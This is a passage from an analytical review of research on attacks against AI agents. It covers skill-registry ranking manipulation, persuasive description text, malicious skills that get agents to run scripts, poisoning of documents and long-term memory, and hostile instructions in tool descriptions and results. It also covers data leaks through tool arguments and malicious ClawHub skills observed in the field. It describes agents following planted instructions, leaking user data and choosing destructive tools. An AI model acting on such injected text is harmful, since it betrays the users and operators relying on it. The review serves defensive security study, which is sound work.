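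| Text tuned on | Beat the original | Average gain in score | Top three | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model itself | 86.1% | 16.4% | 56.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| BGE base | 80.2% | 1.3% | 13.9% | 26.7% | 50.5% |
| BGE small | 79.2% | 1.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% | 49.5% |
| Chance in a field of 21 | – | – | 14.3% | 23.8% | 47.6% |

Chance is a sensible baseline here because all 20 skills in a category took a turn as the attacker's. If Saha and colleagues had entered an unaltered copy of each skill, only copies of the ten best would have had a chance of reaching the top ten, giving a top-ten rate of 45 to 50%, depending on how they broke ties. The attack on OpenAI's own model did far better, with 80% in the top ten and 56% in the top three. The top-ten rate is less impressive than it sounds, because chance would give about half, but the top-three rate is about four times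 what chance would give.

On OpenAI's model, text tuned on the BGE models did no better than chance in the top ten. It beat the original in about 80% of pairs, but the gains were too small to overtake other entries. When the attacker could use the BGE models' internal parameters, the tuned text did somewhat better, with top-ten rates of 58 to 63%. So the attacker needs to know which embedding model a registry uses or be able to see its scores. That isn't hard if the registry uses a commercial model, because the attacker can buy access to the same model and test in private.

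The transfer results in the other direction are odd. Text tuned on OpenAI's model beat the original on the BGE models in only 23 to 24% of pairs. Even text that the program tuned using a BGE model's scores beat the original in only 45 to 53% of pairs on that same model. One possible reason is file length, since text at the end of a long file has no effect if the model processes only the beginning.

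The test probably favours the attacker in two ways. It measured ranks using the same short category query that the program had tuned the text for, whereas users write whole sentences. The added text in the printed examples is also a string of loosely connected words that anyone reading the file would notice.

### What a download is worth

Downloads also count towards a skill's rank on ClawHub. Saha and colleagues model this by adding 0.08 × log(1 + downloads) to the keyword and embedding scores. They don't give the base of the logarithm, so the table shows this term for both common bases.

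| Downloads | Whose figure it is | Natural logarithm | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A new skill | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | An invented example | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 579 | Average ClawHub skill | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 4,566 | Average of the top 20 email skills | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 41,665 | Most downloaded email skill | 0.85 | 0.37 |

An attacker with an average number of downloads starts 0.17 points behind the average top email skill if the logarithm is natural, or 0.07 points behind if it is base 10. If the embedding score is the cosine similarity, which can't exceed one, the average gain of 16.4% from the added text adds 0.05 to a similarity of 0.3 and never more than 0.14. That is too little to close the gap with natural logarithms, but it is enough with base 10 if the original similarity was at least 0.44.

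Because of the logarithm, the first few downloads raise the score the most. With natural logarithms, one download adds 0.055 to a new skill's score, slightly more than the text adds to a similarity of 0.3. Ten downloads add more than the text would at any similarity, assuming its average gain. An attacker might therefore gain more from ten fake downloads than from careful wording.

This may explain the results when Saha and colleagues gave the attacker's altered skills no downloads and compared them with the 50 newest skills on ClawHub. The added text helped the altered versions win 94% of comparisons at launch, but they won only 40% an hour later, after the real skills had collected a handful of downloads.

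With 579 downloads, the altered skills beat the baseline in 74.14% of cases. Some of this advantage may come from the downloads. Half or more of the original travel, tax and prompt skills had fewer than 579. If Saha and colleagues left the originals with their own counts, the altered versions of those less-downloaded skills would have had an advantage even without the added text. The test also compared skills in pairs, so it doesn't show how often an altered skill would reach the first page of results.

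### One sentence in the description

In the selection test, Saha and colleagues gave an agent two versions of the same skill and a task that suited both. One version's description had an extra sentence with a claim that the skill was the best, a command to choose it, or a claim that it was up to date or secure. Across four models, including GPT-5, the agent chose that version in 77.6% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Each model made 2,000 choices, so random variation can't explain the difference. Praise and direct commands worked best, and Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B chose the version with the extra sentence more than 80% of the time on average.

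The sentence may not explain the whole effect. Saha and colleagues say that the versions differed only in the description, but in their printed examples the altered version also has "-pro" at the end of its name. The one full test scenario they print lists the altered version first. A digit in a name affected the choices of the smaller models that Sneh and colleagues tested, so "-pro" could well have an effect of its own. Comparing two neutral descriptions, one of them under the "-pro" name, would show how far the true baseline is from 50%.

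The share also depends on the number of alternatives. A 77.6% share of a two-way choice means the agent picked the altered version about 3.5 times as often as the plain one. If the sentence made a skill 3.5 times as attractive as each of four plain rivals, the agent would choose it 46% of the time. That is close to what ToolTweak achieved on Qwen 2.5, Gemini and Grok, so the two effects may be similar in strength even though the percentages differ widely.

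### From first place to a running script

Most tests of hostile skills begin after the agent has loaded one. In *Surviving the Router*, Najjar, Scionis and colleagues (2026) asked how many of those skills would be loaded if they had to compete with legitimate ones. They used 75 tasks and added one hostile skill at a time to a pool of 2,000 legitimate skills. Each hostile skill came with a script that did one of eight kinds of harm, such as stealing data or deleting files. An attack counted as a full success only if the router, which searches for skills, ranked the hostile skill first and the agent then ran the script.

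Najjar and colleagues first tested SkillJect, an earlier attack that hides malicious code in a script and edits SKILL.md so that the agent runs it. The legitimate versions of these skills ranked first for every task, but the hostile versions ranked first for only 11.0% of tasks. The attacker's instructions make the text less relevant to the user's task, so the router ranks it lower. Instructions in the body of the file would not affect the ranking if the router indexed only names and descriptions.

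Najjar and colleagues say that competition cut the success of existing attacks by 87 to 97%, but they don't show the calculation. SkillJect's first-place rate ranged from 3.1% for data theft to 17.4% for biased outputs, a cut of 83 to 97% if earlier tests always loaded the skill. By either estimate, the router would not have selected the malicious skill in most of these attacks.

The CORSA attack improves a hostile skill in two stages. A language model first rewrites the name, description and instructions until the skill ranks first for as many related tasks as possible. It then revises them so that the agent also runs the script. The attacker can see the router's scores and test the agent's model privately, but can't inspect the internals of either.

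| Tasks | Attack | Ranked first | Full success | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those used to build the attack | SkillJect | 11.0% | 10.0% | 38.3% |
| | CORSA | 32.3% | 22.0% | 38.8% |
| The same tasks, reworded | SkillJect | 4.0% | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| | CORSA | 30.0% | 11.5% | 15.8% |
| New tasks of the same kind | SkillJect | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| | CORSA | 13.9% | 5.4% | 11.8% |

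CORSA nearly tripled SkillJect's first-place rate but only slightly more than doubled its rate of full success. Once ranked first, SkillJect's skills led the agent to run the script 91% of the time, compared with 68% for CORSA's. The two goals conflict because text about the user's task improves a skill's ranking, while insistent instructions make the agent more likely to run the script. When Najjar and colleagues also rewarded skills for blending in, the first-place rate rose again but full success fell.

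A real attacker can't choose the user's tasks, so the 5.4% on new tasks is the more realistic figure, at least for an agent with this router. Rewording hardly affected the ranking, but it halved the rate of full success even though the agent loaded the same skill. The agent also completed fewer of the users' tasks in both new sets. Those sets may be harder, in which case the agent could have failed before it reached the script.

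Tuning for a group of related tasks worked better than tuning for one task and relying on the result to carry over. Ben-Tov and Sharif found something similar for hostile passages in text search. CORSA's results varied a lot between groups, with its skills ranking first for 92% of document and office tasks but only 17% of data science tasks. The first group had only three tasks and the second had thirteen, so the 92% figure is very uncertain.

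The SkillJect results need some caution. In at least three places in the detailed results, its full success rate is higher than its first-place rate, which is impossible under Najjar and colleagues' definition. It also ranked first for 6.8% of data theft trials in the document group, and a single run on three tasks can't produce that percentage. Many repeated runs could, but they wouldn't explain the cases where the full success rate is higher. When Najjar and colleagues added 780 similar competing skills, SkillJect's first-place rate rose from 11.0% to 16.0%, even though adding rivals to an otherwise unchanged pool can't improve a skill's rank. CORSA's advantage is probably real, since it appears on all three sets of tasks, but its size is less certain.

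### Text that works on one router and fails on another

A hostile publisher may not know which router an agent uses. Najjar and colleagues built attacks for three routers and tested each attack on five, with one kind of script. BM25 matches keywords, and the OpenAI router compares embeddings. SkillRouter, R3 and Qwen3 each combine an embedding search with a reranker. The first number in each cell is the first-place rate, and the second is the full-success rate.

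| Built for | SkillRouter | BM25 | OpenAI | R3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRouter | 38.3% / 23.3% | 37.8% / 26.4% | 16.4% / 13.0% | 33.3% / 15.9% | 9.8% / 4.9% |
| BM25 | 37.8% / 15.0% | 51.8% / 31.4% | 20.3% / 15.1% | 38.3% / 27.2% | 14.8% / 13.7% |
| OpenAI | 22.0% / 17.7% | 24.1% / 17.8% | 26.5% / 16.4% | 22.0% / 7.1% | 13.1% / 8.8% |

Keyword search, which ToolFlood's transfer tests left out, offered no protection. Skills built for BM25 ranked first in BM25 searches for 51.8% of tasks, the highest rate in the table. The BM25 formula is also public and runs on any computer, so an attacker needs little equipment to prepare.

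Skills built for BM25 did almost as well on SkillRouter as those built for SkillRouter, but skills built for SkillRouter ranked first less than half as often on OpenAI's embeddings. Qwen3 was the most resistant, with first-place rates of 10 to 15%. But Najjar and colleagues didn't build an attack for Qwen3, so these results show only that it resists text meant for other routers. A publisher who targeted it directly might do much better.

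Full success doesn't follow the ranking closely. The BM25 skills ranked first equally often on SkillRouter and R3, but the agent ran the script for 15.0% of tasks on one and 27.2% on the other. The router doesn't change the skill's instructions, so the difference must come from which tasks the skill ranked first for or from variation between runs. With 75 tasks and one script, a rate near 20% has a standard error of almost five percentage points, so smaller differences in the table mean very little.

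CORSA's skills carried over better than the short additions that Saha and colleagues tested, which lost most of their gain on another model. This is probably because CORSA writes readable text about the task, which any reasonable router should rate as relevant, while a string of odd words that suits one embedding model has no similar reason to work on others.

CORSA's success also depends on the agent's model and software framework. Najjar and colleagues ran the same CORSA skills, built with GPT-5.4, on other models. The full success rate was 19.4% with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6.2% with Qwen3.8-27B, although the router ranked the skills in the same places. Moving from Codex to OpenHands, another framework for running agents, lowered the rate from 22.0% to 16.2%.

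### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The results for ToolHijacker (96%), Saha and colleagues' added text (80%) and CORSA (22%) are not directly comparable, because the studies count different events and use different numbers of competing tools or skills.

| Experiment | What counts as success | Competition | Result | Comparison value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHijacker | The agent picks the tool | MetaTool's 199 tools | 96.43% | No fixed value |
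| ToolTweak on DeepSeek | The agent picks the tool | Four suitable rivals | 81.6% | About 20% |
| Saha and colleagues, ranking | The skill reaches the top ten | 20 skills in its category | 80.0% | About 48% |
| Saha and colleagues, selection | The agent picks the altered version | One near-identical rival | 77.6% | 50% |
| CORSA, ranking | The skill ranks first | 2,000 skills | 32.3% | 11.0% for SkillJect |
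| CORSA, full attack | The skill ranks first and its script runs | 2,000 skills | 22.0% | 10.0% for SkillJect |

The same attack could have very different success rates depending on which step a study measures. Suppose a hostile skill reaches the top ten for 80% of requests and the top five for 65%, as in Saha and colleagues' test. If the agent sees five skills and chooses the hostile one 46% of the time when it appears, it loads that skill for 30% of requests. If it then runs the skill's script 68% of the time, as it did with CORSA's top-ranked skills, the full attack succeeds for about 20% of requests. A study that measured only whether the skill reached the top ten would report 80%. This example combines rates from separate experiments, so the 20% is not a forecast.

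CORSA's rule could also make an attack look weaker than it would be in practice. Najjar and colleagues count anything below first place as a failure, but an agent that sees five skills can choose the second or third. On the other hand, their pool of 2,000 skills is much smaller than a public registry, where first place would probably be harder to reach.

Comparisons within a study are safer because the task, the field and the definition of success stay the same. Readers can reasonably conclude that CORSA beats SkillJect, or that text tuned on the right embedding model beats text tuned on the wrong one. None of these experiments follows a hostile entry from a list of several results, through the agent's choice, to a running script, so an operator can't yet estimate the risk to a real catalogue from any of these percentages.

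## Experiments that corrupt other retrieved context

An agent can select the right tool and still act on false information. When it calls disposable_email_detect, its context may also contain passages from documents, notes from earlier sessions, descriptions of other tools and replies from earlier tool calls. Different people can write to each of these, and the model reads them as one text. An agent with the Judgment Integrity that Qu and colleagues describe would not let such material sway its decisions, but current agents are often swayed by it.

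### Documents

Agents usually get documents through retrieval-augmented generation, the same kind of search that blocker documents exploit. Anyone who can edit a source in the indexed collection, including a customer who posts a review or an employee with access to a shared folder, can put text into the model's context. A false passage stays in use until someone removes it from the index, but it affects only the questions for which the retriever returns it.

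Zou, Geng and colleagues set out two conditions for this kind of attack in PoisonedRAG, which Jawad and Brunel later adapted to tools. The retriever must return the planted text for the target question, and that text must lead the model to the attacker's answer. With five planted texts per question, the original attack succeeded about 90% of the time on collections of millions of texts. The models tested are now several generations old, but the two conditions still help explain why an attack works on one system and fails on another.

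In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran PoisonedRAG on ten models, some of them much newer, with an agent's memory in place of a document collection. The attacker wanted the agent to choose a risky tool over a safe one. The agent retrieved planted text in about 80% of tasks on each of three benchmarks, but how often it chose the risky tool varied a lot. GPT-4o did so in 51 to 78% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 17 to 56%. Each memory held only 300 other records, so the experiment doesn't test the attack on a large collection.

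Whether a recent model resists a planted document seems to depend on what the attacker wants. In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three sets of attacks in which web pages or local files contained instructions to do something the user hadn't asked for, such as sending data to an outsider. Across five recent models, the attacks succeeded in at most 6.2% of cases, and they never succeeded on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the DenialRAG study, however, instructions planted in documents led GPT-5.2 to answer most questions wrongly. This is probably partly because an order to send files away looks out of place on a web page, while an answer to the user's question is what the agent was looking for. The two studies also used different models and set-ups, which may account for some of the difference.

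### How false text becomes a memory

Many agents keep long-term memory, a store of notes that they can read in later sessions. Outsiders normally can't write to this store, but the agent can save what outsiders have written elsewhere. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways this happens:

- The agent obeys an instruction to remember something.
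- It follows a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant.
- It saves a summary when its context fills up or a session ends.
- It turns a finished job into a procedure for next time.

A web page, an email or a tool's reply can become a memory in any of these ways. Current systems cannot reliably track where a memory came from, so the agent may later treat a stranger's claim as something it learned itself.

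Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. Each agent first worked on material containing the attacker's text, then received a related request in a later session. The table shows how often the agent stored the text and how often it both stored it and later acted on it. The second figure is the product of two rates that Dash and colleagues report.

| Attacker's text | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and acted on | Hermes: stored | Hermes: stored and acted on |
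|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to remember something | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
| An order that takes effect after a common user reply | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
| A claim repeated until it survives summarising | 45% | 5% | 85% | 60% |
| A plausible false fact | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
| A false record of a past success | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
| A job with a hostile step, saved as a procedure | Not supported | – | 58% | 36% |

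Since both agents used the same model, their designs must account for most of the difference. Hermes saves notes more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. This makes Hermes better at remembering useful things but also easier to poison.

The rates may not hold for other models or in normal use. For email, Slack and web tasks, Dash and colleagues gave the agent the hostile text in a labelled block and told it to treat the block as untrusted, whereas an agent in normal use would get the text from a tool.

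### How a stored record changes a tool choice

The MemMorph attack uses false memories to change which tool an agent calls. Every tool in the experiment is legitimate, but one is riskier than another for the task. For example, when a server malfunctions, the agent should inspect its logs with diagnose_process before it considers shutting the server down with terminate_instance.

The attacker adds three records to the agent's memory: a supposed fact, a report of a past incident and a recommended policy. All three make the risky tool seem like the sensible choice, though none contains an order to use a tool. When a server problem comes up, the agent searches its memory, finds what look like three separate reasons to shut the server down, and calls terminate_instance. The catalogue is intact, the ranking is fair and both tools work as described.

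The attack's highest success rate was 85.9%, for Claude Opus 4.1 on MetaTool. Its average success rate over the ten models was 78% on MetaTool, 75% on ToolBench and 59% on τ²-Bench, a benchmark for conversational agents. The main comparison doesn't include an agent with a clean memory, so the normal rate of risky choices is uncertain. However, ToolCommander, the least successful attack on Opus 4.1, got it to choose the risky tool in only 26% of MetaTool tasks and 7 to 8% of tasks on the other two benchmarks. Opus 4.1's normal rates are no higher than these, unless ToolCommander made it less likely to choose the risky tool.

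In a test on MetaTool, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time with the mixed set of records, compared with 59.4% with three records of one kind. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the mixed records looking like independent sources that agree. The agent can't tell that one person wrote them all, and a Sybil publisher exploits the same weakness in a registry.

These results assume a powerful attacker who can write directly to the memory store. Zhang and colleagues also delivered the records through ordinary conversation, which lowered the success rate by an average of 9.9%. But that attacker is one of the agent's users, so the attack can affect another user only if the two share a memory. Dash and colleagues exclude shared memory from their tests, so their results are more relevant to a personal agent that reads a stranger's web page.

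### How long a false memory lasts

The false records became less effective as the memory grew. When Zhang and colleagues increased the store from 300 legitimate records to 2,000 without adding more false ones, the attack's success rate fell sharply, but the agent still chose the wrong tool in 43.1% of tasks.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured persistence over a longer series of tasks. They added hostile text to a single tool reply, usually in the first session, then had the agent do ordinary work in office software, travel, banking and Slack. The agent used GPT-5.6-Luna with one of five memory systems. The first three columns of figures in the table come from tasks within one area of work, with hostile text tuned to each memory system. The last two come from a test that was harder for the attacker, with mixed tasks and a memory that already held about 50 earlier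 conversations.

| Memory system | Agent stored the text | Later tasks where it retrieved the text | Later tasks where it did what the attacker wanted | The same, with earlier conversations | Runs with at least one such task, with earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 4.7% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
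| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 2.6% | 22% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 5.3% | 45% |

Nearly every system stored the hostile text, so the differences between systems arise mostly after storage. Graphiti keeps the text of a session, but its searches return short facts extracted from that text. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the store contained the hostile text word for word, but the search results left it out.

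Earlier conversations reduced the effect sharply, because the hostile text competed with more text in each search. The mixed tasks account for only part of the drop between the columns. On mixed tasks without earlier conversations, Letta did what the attacker wanted in about 15% of later tasks, even when more than 30 sessions had passed since the attack. With earlier conversations, the rate was zero. A new agent with an empty memory therefore seems at much greater risk than one that has worked for the same person for months.

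An attack that rarely succeeds on any one task can still matter, because a single success may be enough if the task is a bank transfer. With Memora, the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 5.3% of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45% of runs.

In the session where the tuned text appeared, the agent obeyed it in only 4 to 26% of runs, so checking the agent's behaviour right after it read the text would usually have revealed nothing wrong. With A-MEM, the rate rose from 19% in that session to 44% in later tasks.

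Deleting the original record may not be enough either. When an agent acts on a false memory, it can save a note about what it did, and that note copies the hostile text. For the tuned attacks, among later sessions that retrieved hostile text, 37 to 63% retrieved at least one such copy. Poisoning also seemed to make agents using A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 worse at recalling true information from earlier conversations. An attack on the integrity of memory can thus reduce the availability of what the user told the agent.

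The 85.9% for MemMorph and the 5.3% for MemoryDojo can both be correct because the tests differed. For MemMorph, Zhang and colleagues wrote records directly into a small memory and tested only the situations those records were designed for. For MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues started with a tool reply, relied on the agent to store it, and counted every later task. MemoryDojo's figures are a better guide to what an outsider could achieve against an established agent.

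### Instructions in tool descriptions

A tool's description enters the context when a search returns the tool, or at the start of the session if the agent loads all its tools at once. It stays there whether or not the agent calls the tool, so it can affect how the agent uses other, legitimate tools. Suppose a currency converter's description contains an instruction to copy a certain address on every outgoing email. If the agent follows it, the legitimate email tool will send the copies even if the agent never calls the converter, and the email tool's logs will contain only ordinary calls.

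Zhao and colleagues measured how well this works in OpenClaw without any added defence. They used two benchmarks of attacks through MCP servers, MCPTox and MCP Security Bench, and one of attacks through skill files, Skill-Inject. The last column gives the highest rate from their three tests with web pages and local files.

| Model | MCPTox | MCP Security Bench | Skill-Inject | Web pages and local files |
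|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 66.4% | 68.9% | 60.7% | 6.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.5% | 17.1% | 39.3% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 38.1% | 30.4% | 40.5% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6% | 0.7% | 29.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.6% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |

Every model resisted instructions in web pages far better than those in MCPTox. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a hostile instruction in a tool description looks like part of how the tool is meant to work. This makes sense because the description tells the agent how to use the tool, so the model can't ignore every instruction in it.

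The percentages also depend heavily on the benchmark. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 35.6% of the time in MCPTox and 0.7% of the time in MCP Security Bench, so a company that tested it only on the second might underestimate the risk. The figures may also be too low because the test software always refused when OpenClaw asked for permission to do something sensitive, whereas a busy user might have agreed.

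A publisher can also add the hostile instruction after a user or reviewer has approved the tool. The tools in these tests were hostile from the start, so the tests don't measure how often anyone notices such a change. There is little reason to expect a model to resist an instruction better when it is added later, because the model normally reads only the current description. The change mainly helps the attacker get past the people and scanners that checked the earlier text. Zhao and colleagues' defence, ClawGuard, addresses this for skills by tying each approval to one version of the content and inspecting every new version.

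### False values and instructions in tool results

The tool host can write anything in a tool's reply, and so can other people if the tool passes on their emails, web pages or database entries. A false reply normally affects only the rest of the session, but MemoryDojo shows how its effect can last much longer if the agent saves it.

A tool's reply often describes what the agent should do next, which is partly why Alpay and Alpay treat it as a separate channel from retrieved documents. The reply can also contain a hostile instruction, such as a request for the user's personal data. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that such requests caused GPT-4o to leak information in 86.0% of cases. The agent still completed the user's task 73.1% of the time, down from 75.5%, so most users would have seen no sign of trouble. Attempts to replace the user's task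 with another succeeded in 26.0% of cases and were much easier to notice, because task completion fell from 78.2% to 49.4%.

Those models are old, and newer ones seem to do better. The web and file attacks that Zhao and colleagues ran, which also reach the agent through tool replies, hardly ever worked. But before any tuning, the hostile text in MemoryDojo still got GPT-5.6-Luna to do what the attacker wanted in 21 to 25% of the sessions where that text first appeared.

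A tool's reply can also contain a false value and no instruction. A currency converter might return an exchange rate that is 3% too low, and the agent would then put the wrong amount on an invoice. A filter that looks for instructions would find none, because the reply is a number in the right format from a tool the user wanted the agent to call. A range check would catch a rate that was ten times too high, but probably not this one. To detect the error, the agent would need a second source that the attacker doesn't control.

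The best evidence on filters comes from Dash and colleagues' work on memory. PromptArmor, the detector with the best overall balance, caught 84.4% of hostile texts that contained explicit signals, such as an order to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that contained plausible facts, false records or hostile procedures. One wrong number in an otherwise genuine reply gives a detector even fewer clues, so detectors would probably catch it less often still.

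Xiong and colleagues also ran an experiment that suggests agents don't check plausible replies carefully. They inserted a step in which the agent had made a mistake, then let it continue. When the mistake was calling the wrong tool, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 recovered almost completely. When the agent had called the right tool with a wrong value, such as the wrong city, task completion fell by 13.0 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter version lost 13.6 points, so the larger model was hardly any better at noticing the error. GPT-4o lost only 2.4 points. Although these were the agent's own errors and not attacks, they posed a similar problem, since the reply looked normal but was wrong for the task.

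### From a manipulated list to a data leak

Attacks on retrieval and selection can also expose private data. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three steps in such an attack. The agent selects a hostile tool, the agent passes its context to the tool as arguments, and the tool's code sends those arguments to the attacker. Earlier work had covered the first and third steps, and *ContextLeak* concentrates on the second, getting the agent to hand over the data.

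The attack works through the tool's name and description. The description presents the user's request, the conversation so far or the list of other tools as information the tool needs to work properly. The agent then includes this information in its call, as it would for any other tool, so the tool needs no access to the user's files.

When agents ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.1, they selected the hostile tool in 56 to 85% of cases, depending on the model and the data that the attacker wanted. If the attacker wanted the user's request, the arguments usually contained it almost word for word. An agent can select the hostile tool without revealing all the data that the attacker wants. Jia and colleagues adapted ToolHijacker for comparison, and agents selected its tool nearly as often as ContextLeak's on the model used for tuning. But the arguments sent to ToolHijacker's tool revealed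 only 29% of the names of the user's other tools, compared with 65% for ContextLeak.

In a more realistic test, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose among 20 tools and picked the hostile one in 22 of 100 cases. When it did, the arguments it passed were close in meaning to the private text but not an exact copy. This result points against Jia and colleagues' suggestion that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow descriptions more closely. The longer list may also have lowered the rate, since most of the other tests had only three to five honest tools.

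Four detectors missed at least 97% of the hostile descriptions. One of them was PromptArmor, which had caught most of the explicit orders in Dash and colleagues' test. A request for information that a tool supposedly needs isn't an obvious attack, because legitimate tools also require information. An agent could check whether a tool needs the whole conversation, but Jia and colleagues point out that strict checks would also block legitimate uses.

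All these tests began with the hostile tool already on the agent's list, so they didn't test retrieval. In an open catalogue, the attacker would first have to get the search to return the tool, for example by flooding. If the search returned it for half of all requests and the agent then picked it 22% of the time, the data would leak for 11% of requests. The real figure could be lower, because text that gets an agent to pick a tool can hurt the tool's ranking, as Najjar and colleagues found with skills. The attack also tends to end the task early. In most cases the agent calls only the hostile tool, so the attacker gets the conversation but not the results that legitimate tools would have returned later.

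### How the four kinds of corruption compare

| Material | Who can write to it | How long it lasts | What it can affect | How easy it is to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Anyone who can edit an indexed source | Until someone removes the text from the index | Questions for which the retriever returns the text | Operators can inspect the text, but a false claim may look ordinary |
| Memory | Anyone whose text the agent reads and saves | Across sessions, possibly through new copies | Related tasks, or every task if the agent always loads its memory | Hard, because the original source may be gone and the effect delayed |
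| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher | As long as the tool stays available with that description | Any task while the description is in the context, including calls to honest tools | Scanners can read the text, but they miss plausible requests for data |
| Tool results | The tool host, and anyone whose content the tool returns | Usually one session | The current task and later searches | Filters can catch some instructions, but a false value needs a second source |

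Memory is the most worrying of the four for an agent that works unattended, because it can make a brief exposure last. False text from a document, a tool description or a tool's reply can enter memory and stay there after the source is removed. Scanning records before the agent saves them is only a partial defence. According to *MemPoison* (2026), existing defences of this kind become much less effective when the attack is more complex than a single false record. For an agent without long-term memory, tool descriptions are probably the greater risk, because one hostile publisher can affect how the agent uses every other tool.

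The newest evidence is on tool descriptions and persistence in memory, with tests on models including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. MemMorph's main results include Claude models from 2025, but its tests of mixed records and other memory systems have the same starting figures as its results for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. Dash and colleagues tested only one model.

The evidence is thinnest for false values in tool results. Xiong and colleagues tested only old models, and none of these experiments tests a hostile tool that returns a plausible but wrong number. A simple experiment would change one value in a legitimate tool's output by a few per cent and record whether the agent checks the value, uses it or saves it for later.

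## What has been observed in working catalogues

The best-documented attacks on public catalogues use familiar names and fake installation steps, not the ranking manipulation that researchers have tested in laboratories. Field evidence is harder to interpret than an experiment because nobody knows how many hostile entries a working catalogue contains. Each study finds only what its method can detect, and published rates for skills range from about 2% to 47%.

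### ClawHavoc

In early 2026, attackers put malicious skills on ClawHub in a campaign known as ClawHavoc. Saha and colleagues cite this campaign, along with OpenClaw skills that installed a data-stealing program called Atomic macOS Stealer, to show that attackers already exploit skill registries. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security response team Antiy CERT documented a coordinated campaign, probably ClawHavoc, that uploaded 1,184 malicious skills to ClawHub. Daily submissions to the major skill platforms rose from under 50 to over 500 within weeks. The 1,184 skills would equal about three weeks of submissions at the lower rate, or two days at the higher one.

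Guo and colleagues describe how a typical skill of this kind works. A user asks for help with office documents, and the agent loads a skill called google-workspace. The skill's instructions list a program called openclaw-agent as a requirement and link to a password-protected archive. If the agent treats this as an ordinary installation step, it downloads and runs the program. The skill's own files may contain no malware, and the password makes it hard for a scanner to inspect the archive.

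This attack needs only one ordinary publisher account and a misleading name. The agent may have found the skill through a fair search and chosen it for a sensible reason.

### Who published 703 malicious skills

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. They took skill names and accounts from security blogs, company advisories and incident lists, then searched ClawHub and its mirrors for those skills and others by the same accounts. Registries often remove a malicious skill soon after someone reports it, so the researchers recovered many from the version history of the repositories that hosted them. Two of the researchers read every skill and confirmed that it was malicious.

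| What the skill did | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered malware | 609 | 86.6% |
| Stole credentials | 33 | 4.7% |
| Sent other data to the attacker | 18 | 2.6% |
| Gained extra privileges on the computer | 15 | 2.1% |
| Changed the agent's goals, identity or instructions | 12 | 1.7% |
| Downloaded and ran other code | 7 | 1.0% |
| Other behaviour, not itemised | 9 | 1.3% |

Two accounts published 569 of the skills (81%), and the other 48 averaged fewer than three each. The paper's abstract describes the sample as dominated by a single cryptocurrency-theft campaign, but only 247 skills (35%) target cryptocurrency.

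The collection method probably exaggerates this concentration. When a blog post named a prolific account, the researchers also gathered that account's other skills, but they would have missed a careful attacker with one unreported skill. Still, an earlier public dataset shows a similar pattern. Of its 157 malicious skills, 86 came from a single upload that imitated brands such as Spotify, DocuSign and LinkedIn.

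Malware delivery may also be overrepresented in the sample because existing tools are good at finding it. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, recognised 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. If the people who write public reports rely on such tools, they will miss most credential-stealing skills. The 86.6% therefore describes only known malicious skills, and the mix among all malicious skills could be quite different.

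Only 12 skills attacked the agent itself, but they resemble the laboratory attacks on memory. One, called project-init, added a command to the settings that Claude Code reads at the start of each session. Every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Two others rewrote the agent's stated purpose and told it to collect instructions from other agents and recruit them. A fourth told the agent to run commands without explaining them, which would make the attack harder for the user to notice.

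### Why published rates differ so much

Saha and colleagues cite an audit by the security company Snyk, a survey of skill vulnerabilities and reports that give figures of up to 47%. Guo and colleagues add the number of skills in Snyk's audit that were confirmed as malicious. These figures need not contradict each other, because they don't all measure malicious skills.

| Published rate | What it counts | Source of the figure |
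|---|---|---|
| 1.9% (76 of 3,984) | Confirmed malicious payloads | Snyk |
| 13.4% | Skills with critical issues | Snyk |
| 26.1% | Skills with vulnerabilities | *Agent Skills in the Wild*, by Liu and colleagues |
| Up to 47% | Malicious behaviour or security issues | Reports on ClawHub |

A vulnerable skill may come from an honest developer who stored a password carelessly. If both Snyk figures describe the same sample, about 534 skills had critical issues, and only one in seven of those had a confirmed malicious payload. That ratio is rough because Guo and colleagues say the 3,984 skills came from ClawHub, while Saha and colleagues attribute the 13.4% figure to ClawHub and Skills.sh together.

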